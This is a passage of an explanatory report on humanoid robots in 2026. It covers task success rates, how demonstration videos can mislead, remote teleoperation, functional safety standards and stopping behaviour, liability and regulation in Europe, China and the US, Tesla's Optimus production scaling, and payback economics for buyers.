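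A home is harder to control than a warehouse because people move the furniture and buy new pans, but households can often let a robot try a task several times. Epoch AI classed bedroom tidying as "validated in lab" even though the robot often fails on its first try, because trying again to pick up a sock does no harm.

### What have newer robots achieved?

Robots have improved since Epoch AI's review. Google DeepMind released the model Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and version 2.5 in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the newer version as the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

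DeepMind tested version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks and compared it with an earlier baseline model, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The success rate rose from 5% to 100% for serving pastries with tongs, and from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox. The robot hung up a cardigan 62% of the time and folded trousers 40%, while the baseline model never did either.

These gains are large and quick, and a task with a 0% success rate this year may be routine next year. But the gains vary widely between tasks, so somebody would still need to decide which chores to give a robot that serves pastries perfectly but ruins three in five pairs of trousers.

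The most important result comes from two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. On working production lines, Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, had a 96% success rate at taking metal brackets out of bulk bins and putting them into the right containers, in the order needed for the cars. One DeepMind model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands.

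At 600 tasks a shift, that would be 24 failures, or one every 20 minutes. That success rate is still impressive for a learned model on a real production line. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few more weeks of training had improved performance considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. That is a much smaller drop than in a16z's example of a robot leaving the laboratory.

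DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how fast it worked or how long the trial lasted, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of attempts matters because a 96% success rate could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or 9,600 in 10,000. With 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99.9%.

It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the robot gets each bracket right 96% of the time and a car needs ten, it would fill a container correctly only about two-thirds of the time. If 96% is instead the share of containers with ten correct brackets, the robot gets each bracket right about 99.6% of the time. A wrong bracket may do the most damage if nobody notices it until a worker tries to fit it to a car.

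Customers are cautious as well. GXO, an American logistics company, has agreed to take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

The Chinese start-up Spirit AI reports a 90% success rate on simple tasks in structured living rooms, according to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026). The rate is probably lower in ordinary homes, because "structured" suggests a tidy room with few surprises. Even at 90%, a robot given 30 simple tasks a day would fail at about three of them.

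Gao Yang, Spirit AI's co-founder and chief scientist, expects a "GPT-3.0 milestone" for robots by mid-2027. Gao means a robot that hears a request in ordinary language and makes reasonable movements "to attempt the task", which is a much lower standard than completing it. The comparison also does not imply mass use in 2027, because OpenAI released the GPT-3 language model in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

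### Why do demonstration videos look better than this?

A demo video usually shows one successful attempt, and the viewer can't tell how many attempts came before it. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and one that succeeds 20% of the time will probably succeed at least once in ten. Kulkarni writes that a success rate of 80% makes "a great demo video", while a warehouse needs several nines (99.9% or more) over millions of cycles.

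Many robot demonstration videos are short, heavily edited or sped up, sometimes tenfold. Figure's video of a humanoid sorting parcels was unusual because it ran for an hour without cuts. The company claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of a human worker's speed.

Even in an honest demonstration, the setting can make a task easier. Developers often use the same few objects in the same place, and a person puts everything back between attempts. When Physical Intelligence showed a robot opening a lock, the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Epoch AI that the company had trained it on that particular lock. The demonstration shows that the robot can open that lock, but viewers easily conclude that it can open locks in general.

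DeepMind's July announcement shows that a robot can demonstrate advanced tasks it still fails more than half the time. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, and acknowledges that the robots still have to become faster. According to DeepMind's own charts, reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot succeeded 40% of the time with the ziplock bag, 44% at tying a trash bag and 36% at screwing in a light bulb. It unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time, so tasks that look almost identical on video can differ greatly in difficulty. It picked things up from the floor 45.7% of the time and from a shelf 76.3%.

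DeepMind deserves credit for publishing these figures, since many companies release only videos, but its releases are hard to compare. The July charts show a 32% success rate for a dustpan task, while the November comparison starts from 0% for sweeping trash into a dustpan. DeepMind probably changed the test or used a different baseline.

In some videos, the robot isn't acting on its own. Parts of a July 2026 video of 1X's NEO showed movements that engineers had programmed beforehand or controlled remotely, according to a Wired interview that 钟 (2026) cites in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*. Remote control in a video can mislead viewers, but it can also let a company sell a robot before its AI is good enough.

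### Can people cover for the robot's mistakes?

A company can deploy a robot with a low success rate if a person handles the rest by teleoperation. The operator may take over only when the robot gets stuck, or may do the whole task.

Having remote operators help robots only when they fail can be efficient. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to fix each failure. At 600 tasks per eight-hour shift and a 90% success rate, each robot would need two hours of help, so one operator could handle at most four robots. The limit would be ten robots at 96% and 40 at 99%. The real numbers would be lower because several robots may need help at once. Each extra point of success therefore saves wages, and the robot can start work long before it reaches 99.9%.

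Human rescue depends on the robot detecting that it needs help. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic test measures, among other things, whether a model can predict that a task is impossible and request human help when it is unsure. A robot that succeeds less often but always requests help in time may be more useful than one that succeeds more often but carries on after putting the wrong part in the tray.

Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and that operators had to take over in many unusual situations. Recordings of these takeovers are valuable for training because they show cases the model couldn't handle.

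### What does a buyer of NEO get?

1X offers NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month with a $200 deposit. The company opened pre-orders in 2025 and planned its first deliveries for 2026 (Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). In July, Mielnik expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026).

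It is unclear whether any paying household has a NEO yet. The late-October Компьютерра article has a headline saying that humanoids have finally come to people's homes, but the text mentions only the planned deliveries. Earlier that month, *1X NEO Review (2026)*, by the blogger Mchunu (2026), still described NEO as available for pre-order.

1X's robot NEO can open doors, fetch objects and switch on lights by itself, according to Компьютерра. For harder chores, 1X offers Expert Mode. The owner chooses a task and a time in the app, and a 1X employee with a virtual reality headset then connects to the robot and controls it to do the work. The AI model learns from the recording.

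Human operators have controlled 1X's NEO robot for most of its tasks in independent tests. Wall Street Journal journalist Joanna Stern watched NEO load forks into a dishwasher, wipe a table, fold her sweater and fetch water from the refrigerator, all under the control of a 1X operator. When the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork tried NEO, it couldn't pick an object up from the floor and lost its balance, and a person again had to finish the tasks. Stern's test dates from around the start of pre-orders, so NEO may do more by itself now.

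1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said openly that operators will do a significant part of the work at first and that buyers must accept an employee seeing them and their home through the robot's cameras. 1X says operators connect only with the owner's permission, at the agreed time. Owners can blur people in the picture and declare rooms off limits, and a ring of light on the robot's head shows when someone is connected.

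The arrangement makes sense for the first few thousand robots. 1X gets recordings from real homes, which are hard to obtain any other way, and the customer gets clean dishes. But the arrangement becomes expensive if operators have to keep doing most of the chores. If an operator cost 1X $20 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, and leave nothing for the robot itself. The fee would cover more hours if the operators worked in countries with lower wages.

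Staffing would also limit growth. If 100,000 households each used an operator for an hour a day, 1X would need to fill 12,500 eight-hour shifts a day, which would take about 17,500 employees working five days a week.

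## What must be proved before a robot may work beside people?

A remote operator can free a robot that gets stuck, but can't react in the half second before its arm hits someone, so the maker and the buyer have to show in advance that the robot won't injure the people around it. A high success rate is weak evidence of safety, because a robot that completes 99.9% of its tasks correctly could still hurt someone every week.

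### How engineers show that a machine is safe

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a machine could hurt someone. For each one, they estimate how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. They remove the hazards they can by changing the design, for instance by limiting a motor's force. For the rest, they add safety functions, such as stopping an arm when a worker opens a gate.

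In a safety function, a sensor detects the danger, a controller decides what to do, and the machine reacts. The reaction should bring the machine to a safe state, which for most machines means standing still without power.

The more serious the risk, the more reliable a robot's safety functions must be. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions from a to e. At level e, the strictest, dangerous failures must occur less than once in 10 million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when it is needed.

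Engineers usually calculate the rate of dangerous failures from failure data on the components. They lower it by duplicating important parts and making the system check each one. In a Siemens example of an emergency stop, either of two heavy switches can cut the power, so the stop still works if one sticks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about one dangerous failure in 136 million hours for the whole function.

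### How the rules for cars and robots differ

Carmakers follow ISO 26262 for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. They give each hazard a risk class from A (lowest) to D (highest), based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. A failed rear light is typically class A, while a car that steers itself off the road is class D.

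For class D, random hardware faults must cause the hazard less than once in 100 million operating hours. For classes B and C, the limit is once in 10 million hours.

Because these limits are per hour, they allow more failures in machines that work longer. A million cars running an hour a day would run for 365 million hours a year, so the class D limit allows about four such failures a year. A million robots working 20 hours a day would run for 7.3 billion hours a year, and the limit for level e would allow up to 730 failures of each safety function. Well-designed systems fail less often than the limits allow, and a failed stop injures someone only if a person is in the way. Still, large robot fleets would need lower failure rates per hour than cars to cause as few accidents.

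The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides robots among several standards.

| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | In force, excludes balancing robots |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition in force, revision at final draft in June |
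| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June |

The first part of ISO 10218 treats a robot as an incomplete machine because its dangers depend on the tool it holds and the place where it works (ISO, 2025). The second part covers the finished application, from integration to decommissioning. A maker can therefore do some of the safety work once for a whole model, but someone must also assess each application.

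Robot arms can already work without fences, mainly by slowing down or stopping as a person approaches, or by limiting their force so that a collision doesn't cause injury. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 brought the rules for such robots into the standard. It also added continuous monitoring of speed limits and clearer rules for restricting where an arm may move, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

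### Why can't people simply switch a humanoid off?

When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, the power goes off and the brakes hold the arm. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. Its safe state is standing upright, which requires working sensors, motors and software.

Agility Robotics added a safety controller outside its humanoid robot Digit, but the robot fell when it lost contact with the controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The company still kept its robots behind barriers.

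Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured how long such a halt takes. They had a small Unitree G1 humanoid carry a one-inch cube around a cell of 3 by 1.5 meters. A light curtain guarded the open side and sent the robot a stop command by radio when someone broke its beams. The electronics usually took about 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needed 0.3 to 1 second to come to rest. The team put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds.

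This delay determines how far people must stay away. The standard formula is

S = K × T + C

where K is a person's assumed walking speed (1.6 meters per second), T is the total stopping time and C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm could reach through the curtain before it reacts. With T at 1.1 seconds, the first term alone is about 1.8 meters, more than the shorter side of the cell. If the radio link used its full permitted delay, T would be nearer 1.3 seconds and the distance about 2 meters. The distance also grows if the robot happens to be walking toward the person.

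A humanoid can't always stop immediately. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first, because an abrupt halt could tip it over.

The team also cut the robot's communication link in four different ways, three times each, and the G1 came to a stable stand every time. With only twelve trials, the chance of a fall could still be as high as 22%. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no safety rating for the complete system. Engineers can rate the curtain and controller with established methods, but no one knows how often the robot's balancing software fails.

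Designers can work around this problem. A robot on a wide wheeled base can usually lose power without falling. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that humanoids with legs pose a bigger risk near people than similar robots with wheels. Agility's new Digit 5 can sit down when someone comes too close, so it has much less far to fall.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

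ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover humanoids, four-legged machines and other robots that need active control to stay upright, which existing standards leave out. According to the proposal for the new standard that ISO members considered, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industry.

In June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft out for consultation. It still needed a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, says drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. In August, Ding and colleagues still found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. In October, Koetsier (2026) described the rules for humanoids working without fences as far from ready in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages.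 Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*.

Once published, the draft standard will cover only workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, not homes. A separate second part will cover fitting such robots into particular applications. ISO is revising the service-robot standard that would apply in homes, but Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that present standards overlook balance and people without training, both of which would matter to a family with a humanoid.

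### Why is learned control hard to certify?

An inspector can read the short program in a conventional safety controller, but can't read a robot foundation model that way. The model can also be dangerously wrong when nothing is broken, for example by mistaking a crouching child for a box. The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, because limits on hardware failures don't address them.

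Testing alone can't easily supply this proof. To be 95% confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in 10 million hours, a maker would need about 30 million hours without one. Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would need about four years to reach 30 million.

Homes are the hardest case. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares data for training AI, points to children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from every failure. iMerit sells such services, so it would benefit if robot makers agreed with Cass.

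Engineers usually put a separate, simpler safety system around the learned model. The model decides how to pick up a box, while a small certified controller checks only whether someone has crossed a light curtain or the arm is moving too fast, and stops the machine if so. The proof of safety then doesn't depend on the model. Ding and colleagues also gave their robot a laser-based obstacle stop, but left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established how dependable it was.

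If a certified system can stop a robot's arm whatever the model does, developers can install a better model without proving again that the stop works, though a new task may still create new hazards.

The arrangement is incomplete for legged robots, because the outer system can only order a stop and the balancing software has to carry it out. Without a fence, the robot also has to recognize people. Digit 5 uses AI for this, so a learned model becomes part of the safety function. Agility is contributing to a planned standard on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, under which makers would measure how often their models fail and keep checking them after delivery, when conditions may differ from those in training.

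### Injuries and who pays for them

Industrial robots have a long record of accidents. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with the death of Robert Williams, who was killed by a parts-fetching machine at a Ford plant in Michigan on January 25, 1979. In February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines (The Machine Record, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). Such an interlock normally keeps a machine from running while its door is open, so it can't protect someone who is inside with the door closed.

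Mobile robots bring these risks to people who never chose to work with them. In a case reported in July 2026, a woman sued Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its food delivery robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). She was 73 at the time, according to a police report cited in *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026).

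There seem to be no well-documented deaths or recalls involving humanoids. That is weak evidence of safety, because most humanoids work behind barriers, on stage or in laboratories. Agility mentions public demonstrations in which robots accidentally bumped into or struck people.

In the United States, injured workers normally receive compensation through their employer's insurance and can also sue a robot's maker over a defect. The maker may then blame the integrator, the software supplier or the owner. Faults in a learned model are hard to trace, which complicates such disputes.

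Under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, a company that provides generative AI as software is liable only if it was at fault, but the standard is stricter for AI in a physical body, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A new European Union product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault.

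### New rules in Europe, China and the United States

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It covers software and autonomous behavior as well as mechanical hazards. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning.

In July 2026 the EU moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from its AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, so that makers don't face two separate assessments. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to add the requirements, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The general safety requirements apply in the meantime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks using current technical standards and to take account of the state of science, or they may be liable.

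China is writing many standards at once. In February 2026 it released its first national standard system for humanoids, with safety and ethics as one of six parts (Xinhua, 2026). An August draft proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On November 30 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines under which people must be able to suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026). That requirement is difficult for walking robots because they can fall when stopped. A draft ethics standard for humanoids also includes a one-click switch for emotional features and tamper-proof identification (Stan, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, 2026).

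The main American measure addresses security and foreign supply more than collisions. On July 28 the Federal Communications Commission barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, from the authorization they need for sale in the United States. The FCC (2026) cites spying, remote hijacking and dependence on foreign suppliers. Models it had already authorized can stay on sale, and makers can apply for an exemption. The House of Representatives also passed a bill that would stop the military from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). A new foreign robot can therefore be kept off the market even if it stops safely, while an American one needs no government safety approval before sale. American safety standards for mobile robots are voluntary. ANSI added a part on the duties of users in 2026.

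### Does certification hold robots back?

Ding and colleagues think safety certification limits industrial humanoids more than any lack of ability. Fences cost money and take up floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says a warehouse can't hold 150 robots if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If he means feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet. Delaying the robots can also hurt people, because workers keep lifting loads that a robot could carry.

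The case for certification is that a factory manager can't inspect a neural network and needs some other reason to trust it. Agility argues that each advance in safety opens a larger market, from factories to shops, hospitals and eventually homes. Agility helps to write the new standard and markets safety as its strength, so strict rules might hurt its rivals more than they hurt Agility. But its business doesn't depend on finished rules. Its robot Digit already works at nine customer sites, and the company reports about $300 million in multiyear orders.

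Looser rules would probably not bring humanoids into factories much sooner, because a robot that falls when it loses power would still be dangerous. Robots with wheels and ordinary arms can use existing safety methods, which gives them a head start in work beside people.

A chatbot company has to prove much less before a release. OpenAI could extend GPT-6 to its free users without anyone checking their homes, and it can restrict a feature within hours if something goes wrong. A robot maker that changes how its robot balances or recognizes people needs new evidence that the robot is safe before it goes back to work beside them.

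## How fast can robots be built, and when are they worth buying?

Once a robot is safe enough to sell, its maker has to build it in large numbers, and customers have to find it worth the price. Tesla has the most ambitious production plan in the industry.

### Tesla's Fremont line

Tesla builds its Optimus robots in Fremont, California, where it made the Model S and Model X cars until May 2026. It designed the production line for a million robots a year and has installed most of it, according to Lambert.

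Output is still far lower. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* describes a roughly tenfold increase in output within a few months. Lambert reported in September that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and that managers want to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla doesn't publish its weekly robot output.

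Musk said in October that Tesla would need at least a year to reach the line's full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. If Tesla built 500 a week in August 2026 and reached 20,000 in October 2027, it would have to double its output about every 11 weeks for 14 months. The recent tenfold increase was faster, but it started from small test batches.

According to 易, Tesla plans to deliver its first robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and Musk has told investors not to expect large sales that year. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said a useful, mass-produced Optimus should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that robots could enter homes in about a year. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) points out that Tesla has often missed its dates.

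Until then, most of the robots will stay inside Tesla. Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them for practice, which would take 20 to 40 weeks to build at 500 a week, or a week or less at the full rate.

### How does this compare with cars?

Tesla built 464,391 cars in the third quarter, or about 1.9 million a year at that pace (Tesla, 2026). At full capacity, the Fremont line would make more than half as many robots as Tesla makes cars. That is also slightly more than the capacity of Tesla's Shanghai plant, which can build over 950,000 cars a year (苏, 2026).

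Tesla's next production line, in Texas, is supposed to be ten times as large. Musk described 10 million robots a year as an aspiration and called production on that scale "insanely difficult". According to 苏, Tesla only recently delivered its 10 millionth car.

Carmakers worldwide build roughly 90 million vehicles a year, about 1,800 times the 50,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers were expected to ship in 2026.

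For now, Chinese companies are well ahead of Tesla in supplying customers. They accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid shipments in the first half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to the Global Times, and shipped about 370 a week in the first half. Tesla may already have matched that rate in production in August, but AgiBot's robots went to customers.

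### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says output depends on the weakest link in the supply chain, according to 易. Musk had told investors much the same a year earlier, according to Dolphin Research. If suppliers can make enough of nearly every part for 20,000 robots a week but only enough of one gear for 600, Tesla can finish only 600 robots that week.

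Even rare problems add up when a robot has 10,000 parts. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being in stock and free of defects when the line needed it, and problems with different parts were unrelated, only 37% of robots would be assembled without a missing or faulty part. At 99.999%, the share would rise to 90%. The real situation is less harsh, because many of the parts are identical screws and factories keep spare stock.

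A car has about three times as many parts as a humanoid robot, but carmakers cope because their suppliers have made similar parts for decades. On its second-quarter call, Tesla (2026) said it could buy wheels, mirrors and windshields for its electric cars from existing suppliers, whereas almost everything on its Optimus robot is new. Musk called Optimus the hardest product to scale that Tesla has ever made. He expects output to follow an S-curve, growing slowly for a long time, then quickly, and finally leveling off.

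Gears are one likely bottleneck. The German consultancy Roland Berger counts 25 to 35 actuators in a humanoid, so building a million robots a year would take 25 to 35 million actuators. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) reports long waits for precision gears and strong motors even in pilot programs. When asked at the December meeting how Tesla would get enough gears, Musk said Tesla was inventing new ways to make them, but he named no suppliers.

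Roland Berger also finds that suppliers hesitate to invest in more capacity. A supplier that buys machines to make a particular gear loses money if the robot maker redesigns the joint, and Tesla was still changing parts of its design in October. Roland Berger expects hardware designs across the industry to settle around 2028 or 2029, and supply chains to mature after that.

AI chips could be another bottleneck. Musk says Tesla won't have enough of them to scale up Optimus unless it builds its own chip factory, which it calls Terafab. According to Modern Robotics, Tesla aims for volume production there in late 2028, a year after the Fremont line might reach full speed. Musk has a reason to make Terafab sound necessary because he has to justify its cost to shareholders. But robots compete with data centers for chips and memory, so the growth of chatbots could slow the growth of robots.

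### How long would it take to reach 10 million a year?

If output grows by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = ln(target / current output) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 50,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is a 200-fold increase. It takes 7.6 years if output doubles every year and 4.8 years if it triples.

TechNode cites a forecast that robot shipments will grow from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, or about 70% a year. At that pace, annual shipments would take ten years from 2026 to reach 10 million.

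| Year | Growth of 70% a year | Doubling every year | Tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2028 | 145,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| 2030 | 420,000 | 800,000 | 4 million |
| 2032 | 1.2 million | 3.2 million | 36 million |
| 2034 | 3.5 million | 12.8 million | 328 million |

The last number is more than three times the world's vehicle output, so tripling would have to stop well before then. Roland Berger's baseline forecast is a $300 billion market in 2035. At $30,000 per robot, that would be 10 million robots, which requires growth of about 80% a year for nine years.

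Shipments roughly quadrupled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but growth from a small base is a poor guide to later growth. Increasing output from 50,000 to 100,000 robots a year takes one or two more modest-sized factories, while increasing it from 5 million to 10 million takes five more lines like Fremont, along with all their suppliers, within a year.

### What could keep growth going, or stop it?

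Falling costs could help a lot. Under Wright's law, a rule engineers often use, the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 15%, the cost of a part used only in humanoids halves once the total made reaches about 19 times today's number. Makers could reach that total within a few years, since they have shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids so far.

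Roland Berger estimates that critical parts such as actuators need to become 50% to 90% cheaper. Higher volume alone is unlikely to bring a 90% cut, because if costs fall 15% each time cumulative production doubles, cumulative production would have to grow about 18,000-fold. A cut that large would have to come mostly from simpler designs and new ways of making the parts.

Roland Berger estimates, however, that export controls and similar trade restrictions make critical parts two to three times as expensive. American makers, who have the most trouble using Chinese parts, may therefore benefit less from China's growing production volume.

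Growth also needs money. Tesla can pay for its robot factories with profits from cars, but its operating profit fell 56% in the third quarter from a year earlier. According to 易, the company cut its planned 2026 investment from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion without saying which projects would get less.

Demand may be the hardest thing to sustain. Most humanoids so far have gone to shows, research and data collection. A university that has bought three robots for its laboratory doesn't need 300, and theme parks need a limited number of dancing robots. Companies might buy hundreds of thousands for such purposes, but sales won't reach 10 million a year unless the robots save their owners money.

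### What does a humanoid cost?

Humanoid prices vary widely. Unitree's humanoids sell for under $25,000 on average, and 1X asks $20,000 for NEO. But *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026) reports that one leading developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot. The cheaper robots are usually smaller and less capable, so a factory can't simply buy Unitree's G1 instead.

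Roland Berger expects advanced humanoids to cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, with parts making up about $11,000 of that, including $4,000 for actuators and $1,400 for the hands. The firm projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour, which depends heavily on how much the robot works. A $25,000 robot that lasted five years would cost $2.50 an hour before repairs and electricity if it worked 2,000 hours a year, and about 70 cents an hour if it worked 20 hours a day.

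### How long until a robot pays for itself?

Payback time is how long a robot must work before its savings cover what it cost to buy and install:

Payback time = (price + installation) / (yearly value of work done − yearly running cost)

When a robot replaces human work, the value of what it does in a year is roughly

speed × planned hours × availability × hourly cost of a worker

where speed is the robot's pace as a fraction of a person's. A robot at half speed does half an hour of human work in an hour.

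Suppose a factory buys a humanoid for $300,000, a price within Edwards' range, and spends $50,000 on installation. The robot works at half human speed and costs $4 an hour in electricity, repairs and remote help. A worker costs the employer $30 an hour including taxes and benefits. All of these numbers except the price are assumptions. Half speed is generous, because Epoch AI found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people.

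Each hour of operation then produces $15 worth of work for $4, a gain of $11, so the robot has to work about 31,800 hours to earn back $350,000.

The number of years that takes depends on availability and the number of shifts. The table covers robots assumed to break down every 250 working hours, like the humanoid in the earlier example that needs frequent repairs. It also includes a robot priced at $30,000, the top of Roland Berger's range for 2035, with the same $50,000 installation.

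| How the robot works | Working hours a year | Payback at $300,000 | Payback at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours a day, each repair takes 4 hours (98% availability) | 7,150 | 4.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 20 hours a day, each repair takes a week (64% availability) | 4,670 | 6.8 years | 1.6 years |
| One eight-hour shift on 250 days, each repair takes 4 hours | 1,960 | 16 years | 3.7 years |

Slow repairs lengthen the payback time by more than half, even though the robot breaks down no more often per hour of work. The cost would be higher if a broken robot stopped a production line or the factory had to find a replacement worker at short notice.

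The expensive robot would probably wear out before it paid for itself. A factory arm's parts may last 20,000 to 40,000 hours, but no humanoid has a published record close to that, and Roland Berger says advanced robot hands last less than a year in volume use. The cheap robot needs about 7,300 hours to pay for itself, but even that is almost six times the total running time of the BMW trial.

Installing the cheap robot costs more than buying it. Cutting the cost of installation from $50,000 to $10,000 would halve the payback time, to about six months if repairs are quick. A company that can set up robots quickly could therefore have a bigger advantage than one that builds them slightly more cheaply.

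Whether a robot is worth buying also depends on wages. If a worker cost $8 an hour instead of $30, the robot's work would be worth $4 an hour, which is what it costs to run, so it would never pay for itself at any purchase price.

### Can a slow robot be worth buying?

A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year. A robot that runs 20 hours a day with quick repairs works about 7,150 hours, so it can match one worker's yearly output at 28% of human speed.

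In this example, the $30,000 robot would pay for itself in a little over three years if it worked at a quarter of human speed. At a tenth of human speed, its work would be worth $3 an hour, less than the $4 an hour it costs to run. It would have to work at about 13% of human speed to cover its running costs.

The robot needs enough work to fill the extra hours. A laundry can leave a pile of towels for the night, and it makes little difference whether the robot finishes at midnight or at five in the morning. But on an assembly line, a slow robot holds up the stations after it. The factory could put several robots side by side, but it would have to pay for all of them and find room.

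The robot also needs power for 20 hours. Roland Berger reports an industry target of 16 hours per charge for 2028. Swapping batteries or charging them quickly can already keep a robot running, but both add to installation or operating costs.

Edwards raises a more serious problem, which is that a company that runs around the clock and has several hundred thousand dollars to spend can buy specialized automation instead of humanoids. In parcel sorting, the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour, while specialized robots manage between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. If running costs were equal, a humanoid would have to cost between a third and three-quarters as much as the specialized robot to be as good a buy.

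Edwards co-founded Plus One Robotics, whose parcel-handling systems may have to compete with humanoids, but his argument holds for any high-volume job that stays the same for years. Humanoids have a better chance where no single task fills the day. A robot that unloads a truck in the morning, sorts returns in the afternoon and cleans at night could be worth more than three specialized machines that each sit idle most of the time, provided it can do all three jobs.

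### Who bears the risk when a robot is rented?

Companies can also rent robots, an arrangement often called "robots as a service". The customer pays by the month, by the hour or by the task, and the supplier still owns the robot. The contract determines who loses money when a robot breaks down.

A customer who rents a NEO for $499 a month would take about 40 months to spend its $20,000 purchase price. If the robot wears out after two years and the customer returns it, they have paid about $12,000. Renting therefore moves the risk that the robot wears out early from the customer to 1X.

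A customer on a flat monthly fee may still have to pay during shorter interruptions, such as a week when the robot is out of service. Contracts can guarantee a minimum availability and reduce the fee when the robot falls short. Paying per task protects the customer further, because the supplier earns nothing while the robot stands still and less when it works slowly. This gives the supplier a strong reason to keep technicians and spare parts nearby.

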